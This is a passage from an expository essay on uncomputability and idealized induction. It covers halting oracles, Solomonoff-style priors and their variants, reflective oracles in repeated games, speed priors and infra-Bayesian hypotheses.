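Explanations would only partly help us check someone who claims to be a halting oracle. We can confirm that a program halts by running it, but her claims that programs run forever need other evidence, such as a proof. Suppose a computable procedure for checking her evidence never accepts a false claim, and that for every program that runs forever, there is some finite piece of evidence it would accept. We could then solve the halting problem without her by running the program while searching through all possible pieces of evidence, until either the program halted or the procedure accepted something.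 Turing proved that this is impossible. So for any reliable computable procedure, there are programs about which she could be right but unable to convince us.

We could still have good reasons to believe her. For example, neuroscientists might find an organ in her brain whose behavior is uncomputable according to a well-tested physical theory.

People's record on the halting problem suggests that they are not halting oracles. In 1989 researchers found a Turing machine with five states and two symbols that halts after 47,176,870 steps. It took another 35 years to prove that any machine of that size that runs longer never halts. A large online collaboration had to work through the cases, and a computer checked the proof. This is only weak evidence about minds in general, but it is what we would expect if mathematicians reason by computable means.

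### Talking about things we cannot compute

A computable mind could define Ω, prove theorems about the halting sequence and discuss whether the universe is computable, as people do. Talking about an uncomputable object doesn't require computing it, just as talking about an infinite set doesn't require listing its members. A definition of the halting sequence is a short string of symbols, and a program can print it and derive consequences from it. A program can also check Turing's proof that no program can produce the sequence, as computer proof checkers already do.

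A more interesting version of the objection is about meaning. When a mathematician says that a program never halts, she means that it doesn't halt after any ordinary finite number of steps. No list of axioms that a program could use fully captures this meaning. Any such list also fits structures with infinitely large elements, and in some of these, a program that really runs forever counts as halting after an infinitely large number of steps. If people nevertheless mean only the ordinary numbers, they seem to grasp something that goes beyond rules for manipulating symbols.

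Perhaps the mathematician's words do refer to the ordinary numbers, but philosophers disagree about what gives words their meaning, and a computer program's words might get theirs in the same way. The regret bound doesn't depend on what she means. If a program could produce the same forecasts as the mathematician, the agent will predict almost as well as she does over the long run. Her grasp of the ordinary numbers would be a problem only if it led her to forecasts that no program could produce.

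### What computable agents can believe

Even if we can't verify that minds are computable, we can ask what would follow if they are. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild argues that it would change which rules of rationality apply to us. Some philosophers study ideal agents with no limits, while others study agents with a particular memory and speed, so what is rational varies between agents. Lopez-Wild proposes a middle way that assumes only that an agent's thinking is computable, which makes the limit the same for every agent. He combines this limit with the principle that "ought" implies "can", and concludes that a rule no computable agent could follow isn't binding on real agents.

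His main example is a dispute about a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Each ticket must have probability zero, because any larger probability would add up to more than 1 over enough tickets. Yet some ticket is certain to win. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought that a rational person could have such beliefs. They are finitely additive, meaning that for any finite number of sets with no members in common, the probability of the combined set is the sum of their probabilities. But they are not countably additive, because the probabilities of all the tickets add up to 0 instead of 1. Most of modern probability theory requires countable additivity.

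Lopez-Wild proves that no computable probability measure is merely finitely additive, under certain assumptions about how a program receives its input. In the case of the lottery, suppose a program has to estimate the probability that the winning ticket is in some set by reading an endless list of facts about the set, such as "it contains ticket 7" or "it contains nothing above ticket 100". The first facts are that the set contains ticket 1, ticket 2, ticket 3 and so on. If this continues forever, the set contains every ticket and the right answer is 1, so at some point the program has to output an estimate above 0.9. If it does this after a million facts, the next fact could still be that the set contains nothing above ticket one million. The right answer would then be 0, so the estimate the program has already output would be wrong.

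Lopez-Wild concludes that bounded agents with coherent beliefs must have countably additive beliefs, whether or not they think they should. This conclusion depends heavily on the use of endless lists to represent sets. Some sets follow a repeating pattern from some point on, such as the even numbers or the multiples of 3. Each of these sets has a finite description, and we can give it a probability equal to its long-run share of the tickets. The even numbers get 1/2, the multiples of 3 get 1/3, and any single ticket gets 0. These probabilities are finitely but not countably additive, and they are easy to compute from the descriptions. The theorem applies to this family of sets only if the program has to identify them from endless lists. Lopez-Wild defends this way of coding sets as standard, but people usually think about sets such as the even numbers by their descriptions.

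He also assumes that no real agent can do more than a Turing machine. His conclusions about what people cannot believe depend on this claim about brains. Even a computable rule may be impractical, since his theory ignores limits on time and memory. The principle that "ought" implies "can" also counts against M, because if no computable agent can use M, then on his view no real agent is irrational for failing to use it.

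### Müller's observers without a world

The physicist Markus Müller tries to derive a world from minds. Physicists usually predict what someone will experience by working out what happens around them. Müller wants a theory that also predicts what you will see next when physics gives no clear answer, for example if someone is about to copy your brain into several computer simulations.

In the version in *Law without law* (Müller 2017), a finite string of binary digits completely describes an observer at a given moment. We can picture the string as a record of everything that matters to how a brain works, including unconscious memories. At each step the string gains one digit, and normalized M gives the chance that the digit is a 0 or a 1. This chance is a law of nature rather than a belief of the observer. For example, an insect at the edge of a table has some chance of falling even though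 it can't calculate probabilities. The theory doesn't assume an external world or a computer that runs the observer. Its predictions are only the claims that hold for every choice of universal machine.

Müller then proves that an observer may come to see what looks like a world with computable laws. For any computable measure μ, the observer's chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). Solomonoff's convergence theorem implies that the sequences on which M's predictions converge to μ's have probability 1 under μ. M dominates μ, so these sequences have probability at least 2^(−K(μ)) under M, and normalizing M doesn't lower this bound.

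If an observer's chances converge to a computable measure, it seems to the observer as if a program were generating a world and showing them part of it. The guaranteed minimum probability of this happening is larger for simpler laws. It is about one in a thousand for a law with a 10-bit program and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for one with a 1,000-bit program. Müller says he doesn't know whether the observer's chances are certain to converge to some computable measure. He has therefore shown that apparently lawful worlds are possible outcomes of his theory, but not that an observer should be confident of finding one.

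In the theory, other people are patterns within the apparent world. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, explain that if a friend's state contains much more information than the laws that describe her, what you see happening to her will eventually match what the theory predicts for her own experience. Otherwise, you might see her watch the sun rise while the theory assigns quite different probabilities to her own experience. Müller calls such cases probabilistic zombies.

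The theory makes strong assumptions, including that a finite string can capture everything about an observer. This rules out minds that depend on exact real numbers or on quantum states that no such string could describe. The mathematical version also assumes that observers never lose information, because each new state contains all the earlier ones. People do forget, and Sienicki (2024) stresses in *Algorithmic Idealism I* that nobody has extended the theorems to observers who forget. McQueen objects that it is unclear what the theory's chances are chances of. He argues that if a lasting self moves from one state to the next, the theory should include it as a basic ingredient, but if there are only states, it is unclear who moves between them. He and Müller leave readers to decide whether Müller can answer this objection.

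The theory also doesn't describe minds as computable. Normalized M is uncomputable, so no program could calculate the exact chances of what an observer will experience, though in the long run these chances may come very close to those given by a computable law.

Müller's result also cannot count as independent evidence that the world is computable. If we replaced M with a similar mixture built from programs that can consult a halting oracle, the same proof would give observers a positive chance of seeing a world whose laws no ordinary program can compute. His theorem leads to computable laws because his postulate uses ordinary programs. He defends that choice partly by arguing that computability belongs to the structure of logical reasoning itself, and partly by arguing that Solomonoff's method works wherever physics does. The second argument relies on the physical Church-Turing thesis.

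## Would a wider or a narrower set of hypotheses serve better?

Like Müller's proof, the regret bound and the convergence theorem would still hold if the programs could consult a halting oracle. An agent could therefore use a larger set of hypotheses than the computable measures, which would prepare it for more kinds of world, or a smaller set, which might be easier to use.

### Programs that can correct their output

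M's machine can never erase a digit, so it can't print the halting sequence. It would have to determine that a program runs forever before printing that program's 0. Schmidhuber considers machines that may change earlier digits, as long as each new version of the output comes later in alphabetical order than the last. Such a machine can print the halting sequence by starting with all 0s and changing a program's 0 to a 1 if the program halts. The first n digits have only 2ⁿ possible versions and can never return to an earlier one, so they eventually stop changing.

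Feeding coin flips to a universal machine of this kind yields a prior, E, that dominates M. One short program produces the whole halting sequence, so E gives that sequence a positive probability. An agent that uses E therefore has a bounded total loss on the sequence, while M's loss on its first n terms grows like log₂ n. The gap is much wider for Chaitin's constant, Ω, where M loses about n bits on the first n binary digits and E's loss never exceeds a constant. E's loss is bounded because a machine that can revise its output upwards can produce all the digits of Ω by adding up the probabilities of halting programs.

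E is limit computable, because Schmidhuber shows that E(x) is the difference between two numbers that a program can approximate from below. Its predictions are therefore limit computable too, just like M's. Anyone who accepts M as an ideal because its predictions are limit computable has to explain why E isn't a better one. They could correctly object that E's estimates for the digits of Ω settle too slowly to help anyone, but no program can determine when M's estimates have settled either.

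We could also let machines correct their output in any way, provided that each digit eventually settles. Some programs for these machines flip a digit back and forth forever, and Schmidhuber proved that no limit-computable procedure can identify all such programs. The resulting prior is not limit computable.

Mixing only the limit-computable distributions doesn't help, because no limit-computable distribution dominates all the others. Schmidhuber's paper includes a proof of this by Hutter. Hutter starts with any limit-computable distribution P over the whole numbers and divides the numbers into blocks, the nth running from n² to (n + 1)² − 1. In each block, he takes the number with the lowest probability under P and gives it n times that probability. The 100th block, for example, has 201 members, so the least probable one has at most 1/201 of the block's total, and a hundred times that is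 still less than half the total. The new probabilities therefore add up to less than 1. The new distribution is also limit computable, after a small adjustment that stops the chosen numbers from changing forever. It exceeds P by a factor that grows without limit from block to block, so P doesn't dominate it.

### Giving every program a halting oracle

A more radical change is to let every program query a halting oracle about whether any ordinary program halts. The resulting prior, H, covers every limit-computable hypothesis. Unlike an agent that uses M, an agent that uses H could come to believe that a black box contains a halting oracle.

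This extra generality can increase log loss only very slightly. If ten bits are enough to make the machine ignore the oracle, H's loss is at most about ten bits greater than M's on any sequence. A cautious agent could give M a weight of 99% and H 1%. Its loss would then never exceed M's by more than 0.015 bits, or H's by more than 6.7 bits.

H is harder to compute than M. It learns every limit-computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument its predictions can't be limit computable. H also has M's original problem one level up, because its oracle answers questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that use the oracle. If a printer listed which of those programs halt, H would lose about log₂ n bits on n answers, as M does on the ordinary printout.

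| Prior | Total loss on n digits of the halting printout | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| M | Grows like log₂ n | Limit computable |
| E (output may be revised upwards) | Bounded | Limit computable |
| Any correction that settles | Bounded | Not limit computable |
| H (programs with a halting oracle) | Bounded | Not limit computable |

### Berry's paradox

In his 2009 thread, Dai used the Berry paradox to argue that no formally defined prior is truly universal. The paradox is that "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in under twenty words" seems to define a number in twelve words. Similarly, for any formally defined prior P, let x be the first string, in some fixed order, whose probability under P is below a tiny threshold such as 2^−1,000,000. This describes x briefly, so if things with short descriptions should have a reasonably high prior probability, x should be far more probable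 than the threshold, but by definition it isn't.

The argument also works without any assumption about simplicity. In a slightly simplified version, let xₙ be the first string with a probability below 4⁻ⁿ under P. Let Q be the distribution we get by starting every string at probability 0 and adding 2⁻ⁿ to the probability of xₙ for each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Then Q gives xₙ more than 2ⁿ times the probability that P does. This factor grows without limit as n increases, so P doesn't dominate Q. Hutter's proof about limit-computable distributions works in much the same way.

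Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* adds an argument based on Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences. Suppose we build a prior from definitions in some rich mathematical language instead of programs, and weight each definition according to its length. An alien then claims to have a device that correctly decides whether any sentence of that language is true. The language can't define what the device does, so the prior gives the alien's claim a probability of zero. Dai thinks a person would give it a small positive probability.

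Several commenters on the post replied that a description of x has to include a description of P, so if P is complicated, x is too, and a low probability is reasonable. This reply doesn't work for M, which has a short definition. But M can be defended in another way, because its standard of simplicity counts only programs as descriptions. A program that searches for x would have to confirm that M(x) is below the threshold. It can only approximate M from below, so it can rule strings out but never confirm that it has found the right one. So x has a short definition but no correspondingly short program, and giving it a low probability is consistent with M's standard. Dai answered that an uncomputable physical process might find x and present it to us, so a correct version of Occam's razor should count short definitions as descriptions too.

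Another commenter objected that the problem has little to do with induction, because no set of formal languages includes one that can define truth for the whole set. Dai agreed that Tarski's theorem affects more than induction, but he still wanted either a method that gives every such device a nonzero probability or a principled reason for giving it zero.

### Is "computable" an arbitrary place to stop?

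If every definable prior leaves out some definable hypothesis, the fact that M does too can't be a decisive objection to it. But this doesn't show that we should choose the set of computable hypotheses rather than a narrower or wider one.

Abram Demski pointed out in Dai's thread that the regret bound alone is no reason to prefer computable hypotheses to a wider set, because wider priors such as H dominate M and so also do nearly as well as every computable method. He added that nobody can approximate the widest priors to any desired precision, but a program could partly approximate them by trying to prove that particular descriptions settle. He asked whether this was importantly different from approximating M.

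Demski described what is probably the best case for considering only computable hypotheses, though it assumes that reasoners are computable. A computable reasoner with a wider prior has to approximate it with a program, and by the regret bound no program can beat M by more than a constant, even in a world that contains oracles.

The argument makes the stopping point depend on what reasoners can use, which its defenders may not welcome. One commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suggested that if someone built a device with uncomputable output, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it produces. An agent with a halting oracle would then have good reason to use H. By the same logic, an agent that can't run slow programs has less reason to include them.

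### When the world contains another agent

Uncomputable hypotheses can also arise without strange physics. Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies forever. In each round, both secretly choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Ben wins if they differ. Each uses M to predict the other's next choice, then picks the side more likely to win.

The record of their games can't be computable. If it were, both would learn to predict it, and each would then win nearly every round, which is impossible. So neither player's list contains a program that correctly predicts every round. The regret bound still holds, so Ann predicts Ben nearly as well as any program could, but she isn't guaranteed to learn how he plays.

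In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players of an infinitely repeated game will come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others really use and chooses the best response to their own beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. Kalai and Lehrer called the condition on the priors a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet because a player's strategy depends on their beliefs, so a set of strategies has to be large enough to contain the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in that same set they face.

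A small set of strategies can contain a best response to any belief about which of them the opponent uses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then always defects. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies has a best response in the set. But if we add tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

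John Nachbar proved in 1997 that, in many repeated games, if a set of strategies meets certain mild conditions on its variety and players learn to predict every strategy in it, the set cannot also contain those players' best responses. Matching pennies shows why. If both players use deterministic strategies and learn to predict each other, both would have to win the same round, but only one player can win a round.

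### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced the year before. Given a program and a fraction p, the oracle answers whether the program prints a 1 with probability greater than p. The program may flip coins and consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above p, and no if the program prints a 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer either way, or at random.

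That freedom prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will print a 1 with probability greater than one half, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print a 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always print a 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes half the time. The program then prints a 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

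Suppose an agent's list contains every environment that a program with access to this oracle can generate. Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's own mixture is one of these, and that a program with the oracle can also make the agent's best choice. To choose between two actions, the program queries the oracle about which has the higher expected reward. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which is harmless because either action is optimal. An environment that contains a second agent of the same kind is therefore on the first agent's list.

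In a single round of matching pennies between agents who know each other's strategies, the oracle's answers have to produce the usual equilibrium. If Ben chose heads with probability 0.6, Ann's best response would be heads every time. Ben would then do best to choose tails every time, which contradicts the 0.6. Their strategies are consistent only if both choose heads with probability exactly one half.

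The new list contains every computable environment and some that no program without the oracle can generate, but it is a smaller extension than H. Leike and colleagues prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists by describing a search that constructs one. At stage k, the search chooses approximate answers to the first k questions and runs the relevant programs for k steps to look for inconsistencies. If it can't extend its answers to the next stage, it changes an earlier one. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every answer eventually settles. They also show that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. When a program runs forever without printing anything, any answer from the oracle is allowed, so the answer doesn't reveal that the program never stops.

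### Do the agents learn to play well?

Even if each agent's hypotheses include the other player, a bad prior can still trap them when they don't know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues imagine that Ann, who wins when the two choices match, repeats the cycle heads, heads, tails forever while Ben always chooses heads. Ann wins two thirds of the rounds. She could win every round by always choosing heads, and Ben could win every round by choosing the opposite of Ann's cycle. But each has a dogmatic prior, like the one Leike and Hutter constructed for a single agent, and is almost certain that any departure from the present pattern leads to zero reward forever. Neither experiments, so they never reach an equilibrium.

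Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. The agent keeps exploring because it eventually acts on every environment it still considers plausible. Leike and colleagues report that, in any computable environment with several such agents, the probability that they play close to a Nash equilibrium tends to 1. The agents' strategies are limit computable, as is the reflective oracle.

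Kalai and Lehrer were looking for a different result, one about ordinary Bayesians who know the game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, say in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper did not fully or correctly formulate and prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They prove that Bayesians whose beliefs cover the new class of strategies approach an equilibrium in any known, infinitely repeated game. They find this surprising in games like matching pennies, where the equilibrium requires random choices, because nothing obliges a Bayesian to choose at random.

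The solution requires all the agents to have the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can differ when a question has several consistent answers. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, for example, both keeping left and both keeping right are consistent, and a shared oracle determines which they do. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known solution to the players' beliefs about one another. Real players have to reach a shared solution through convention or experience, and the theorems don't show how they would.

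An agent might also need to predict itself. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a late 2025 paper by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, focuses on agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can take its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose, so two of them may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where ordinary AIXI-style agents would defect. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way. However that dispute is resolved, any agent that is part of the world it predicts needs a set of hypotheses that includes itself.

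This is a better reason for going beyond the computable measures than the possibility of aliens with oracles, because we know that the world contains other reasoners. But it applies most directly to ideal agents. Two players who run actual programs produce a computable record, which M can learn. The players still face a smaller version of this difficulty. If Ann's program considers only opponents that run faster than it does, it leaves out any opponent like itself.

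### Penalizing slow programs

According to the defence based on universal optimality, the agent's list needs to contain only methods that someone could use. No person or machine could use a method that takes longer than the age of the universe to predict the next digit, so this argument seems to support a much smaller class than the computable measures. Schmidhuber made a similar point about worlds, asking why we should stop at requiring computability if computation time matters at all.

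His alternative is the speed prior, which reduces a program's weight according to its running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version with a simple formula:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x)

The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, as in M, and t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time therefore halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. A 10-bit program that takes 2²⁰ steps, about a million, has the same weight as a 20-bit program that takes 2¹⁰, about a thousand. Schmidhuber's original version is roughly the same sum with the length counted twice, so it would give the 10-bit program about a thousand times as much weight as the 20-bit one.

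The penalty is mild for patterns that are quick to compute. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n digits of a sequence in n² steps. After a million digits it has taken 10¹² steps, so its weight is about 2⁻¹⁴⁰, and the agent's total loss is at most about 140 bits, compared with 100 for M. If the program needed 2ⁿ steps, the limit would be 100 + n bits, which is more than the agent would lose by guessing.

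Filan and colleagues prove that an agent using their version makes only about log n mistakes on the first n digits of any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n). They also prove a weaker guarantee for random sources whose probabilities are quick to estimate. They couldn't extend that guarantee to Schmidhuber's version, which counts a program's length twice. A program that prints a record of coin flips has to contain the flips, so the double counting gives the record roughly the square of the probability it should have.

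Unlike M, both speed priors are computable. But neither is computable in polynomial time, and the proof uses Putnam's recipe again. If a fast program could calculate the prior, a slightly longer one could quickly print a sequence that the prior always predicted wrongly, although the prior is supposed to learn all such sequences. The known methods of calculating the priors take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and far longer for the other. Narrowing the class of hypotheses has therefore not produced an agent that belongs to the class itself.

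A designer can get a usable agent by limiting in advance how complex and how slow the sources it has to predict can be. Filan and colleagues mention a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. It runs in polynomial time and predicts every source within the limits the designer chooses. But it may fail on a source that is slightly too slow, and the theory doesn't determine where the limits should be, whereas the definition of "computable" doesn't depend on such a choice.

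The speed prior is harder to defend as a claim about the world. Schmidhuber suggests that if a programmer is running our universe, she probably uses the most efficient method for computing all universes, which would make slow universes improbable. He infers that the universe has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ of lasting 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far, if its later states are no easier to compute than its earlier ones. Without the programmer, it is unclear why our universe should be quick to compute, and quantum mechanics gives some reason to think it isn't. The best general methods for simulating 300 entangled particles on an ordinary computer take something like 2³⁰⁰ steps, so the speed prior lowers the probability of a hypothesis that requires such a simulation by a factor of about 2³⁰⁰. A theory on which quantum mechanics fails for systems too large to simulate would avoid that penalty.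 The agent would therefore expect large quantum computers not to work, even though it had no physical reason to expect this.

### Describing only part of the world

In all these priors, each hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, drops this requirement. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. Economists had studied this rule for decades as a way to handle uncertainty that people can't express as a single probability.

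Suppose every even-numbered digit of a sequence is a 0, and the odd-numbered digits follow no rule that the agent knows. An ordinary hypothesis has to give probabilities to the odd digits too, and if these come from an uncomputable source, every computable distribution may get them wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead use as its hypothesis the set of all distributions that assign probability 1 to a 0 at every even position. This hypothesis is true whatever the odd digits are. The set has a one-line definition, although most of its members are uncomputable, including one that puts the halting sequence in the odd positions.

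Suppose the agent may guess each of the first 100 digits, winning a point for a right guess, losing one for a wrong guess, and getting nothing if it passes. If it guesses 0 at the even positions and passes at the odd ones, it wins 50 points under every distribution in the set. If it also guesses 0 at the odd positions, it could win another 50 points, but if every odd digit is a 1, its total falls to zero. No strategy can guarantee an expected total above 50, because the set includes a distribution that decides the odd digits by fair coin flips. The agent therefore guesses the even digits, which it can predict, and passes on the odd ones.

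The agent can also learn which rule holds. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one on which the digits at even positions are all 0s and one on which they are all 1s. It evaluates a strategy by finding the worst-case score under each hypothesis and taking the weighted average. Always guessing 0 at the even positions has a value of zero, since it wins 50 points under one hypothesis and loses 50 under the other. Passing on the first even position and then guessing the digit that appeared there at every later one guarantees 49 points.

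Normalized M also learns to predict the even digits, so the infra-Bayesian agent's gain comes mainly from how it acts on the odd ones. If the odd digits come from an adversary like the one in Dai's guessing contest, M's probabilities approach one half but may stay slightly on the wrong side of it. An agent that trusts them would then expect a tiny profit from each bet and lose a point every time, while the infra-Bayesian agent declines to bet.

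Updating is more complicated than in the ordinary theory. Suppose a hypothesis contains two distributions, A and B, and under both the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After a 0, the agent receives a reward of 1 under A and 0 under B. After a 1, it chooses between a safe reward of 0.4 and a gamble that gives 0 under A and 1 under B. Before seeing the digit, the agent should plan to gamble, because that plan has an expected reward of 0.5 under both distributions, whereas the safe plan has 0.7 under A but only 0.2 under B. If the digit is a 1 and the agent simply updates both distributions, however, the gamble's worst case is now 0. The agent would then abandon its plan and take the safe reward, even though it already knew the digit might be a 1 when it made the plan.

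Kosoy and Appel prevent this by attaching a number to each distribution: the expected reward from the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. In the example, A's number is 0.5, for what the agent would have received after a 0, and B's number is zero. With these numbers included, the gamble again has a worst case of 0.5 and the safe choice 0.2, so the agent keeps to its plan. However, its beliefs after an observation then depend on rewards it can no longer receive, which many Bayesians would find hard to accept as a description of belief.

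An agent that allows sets of distributions as hypotheses must still restrict itself to a countable class of them, because there are more sets than any prior can give positive weight to. Sets with computable descriptions are the natural choice. This restriction is less severe than it was for single distributions, because a hypothesis only needs to describe part of the world correctly. But a vague hypothesis offers little guidance. If the set contains every distribution, no bet has a guaranteed profit, and the agent in the guessing game would pass on all 100 digits. The agent can also be too cautious when a hypothesis leaves open a remote disaster, because it gives the worst case full weight however unlikely a reasonable person would think it.
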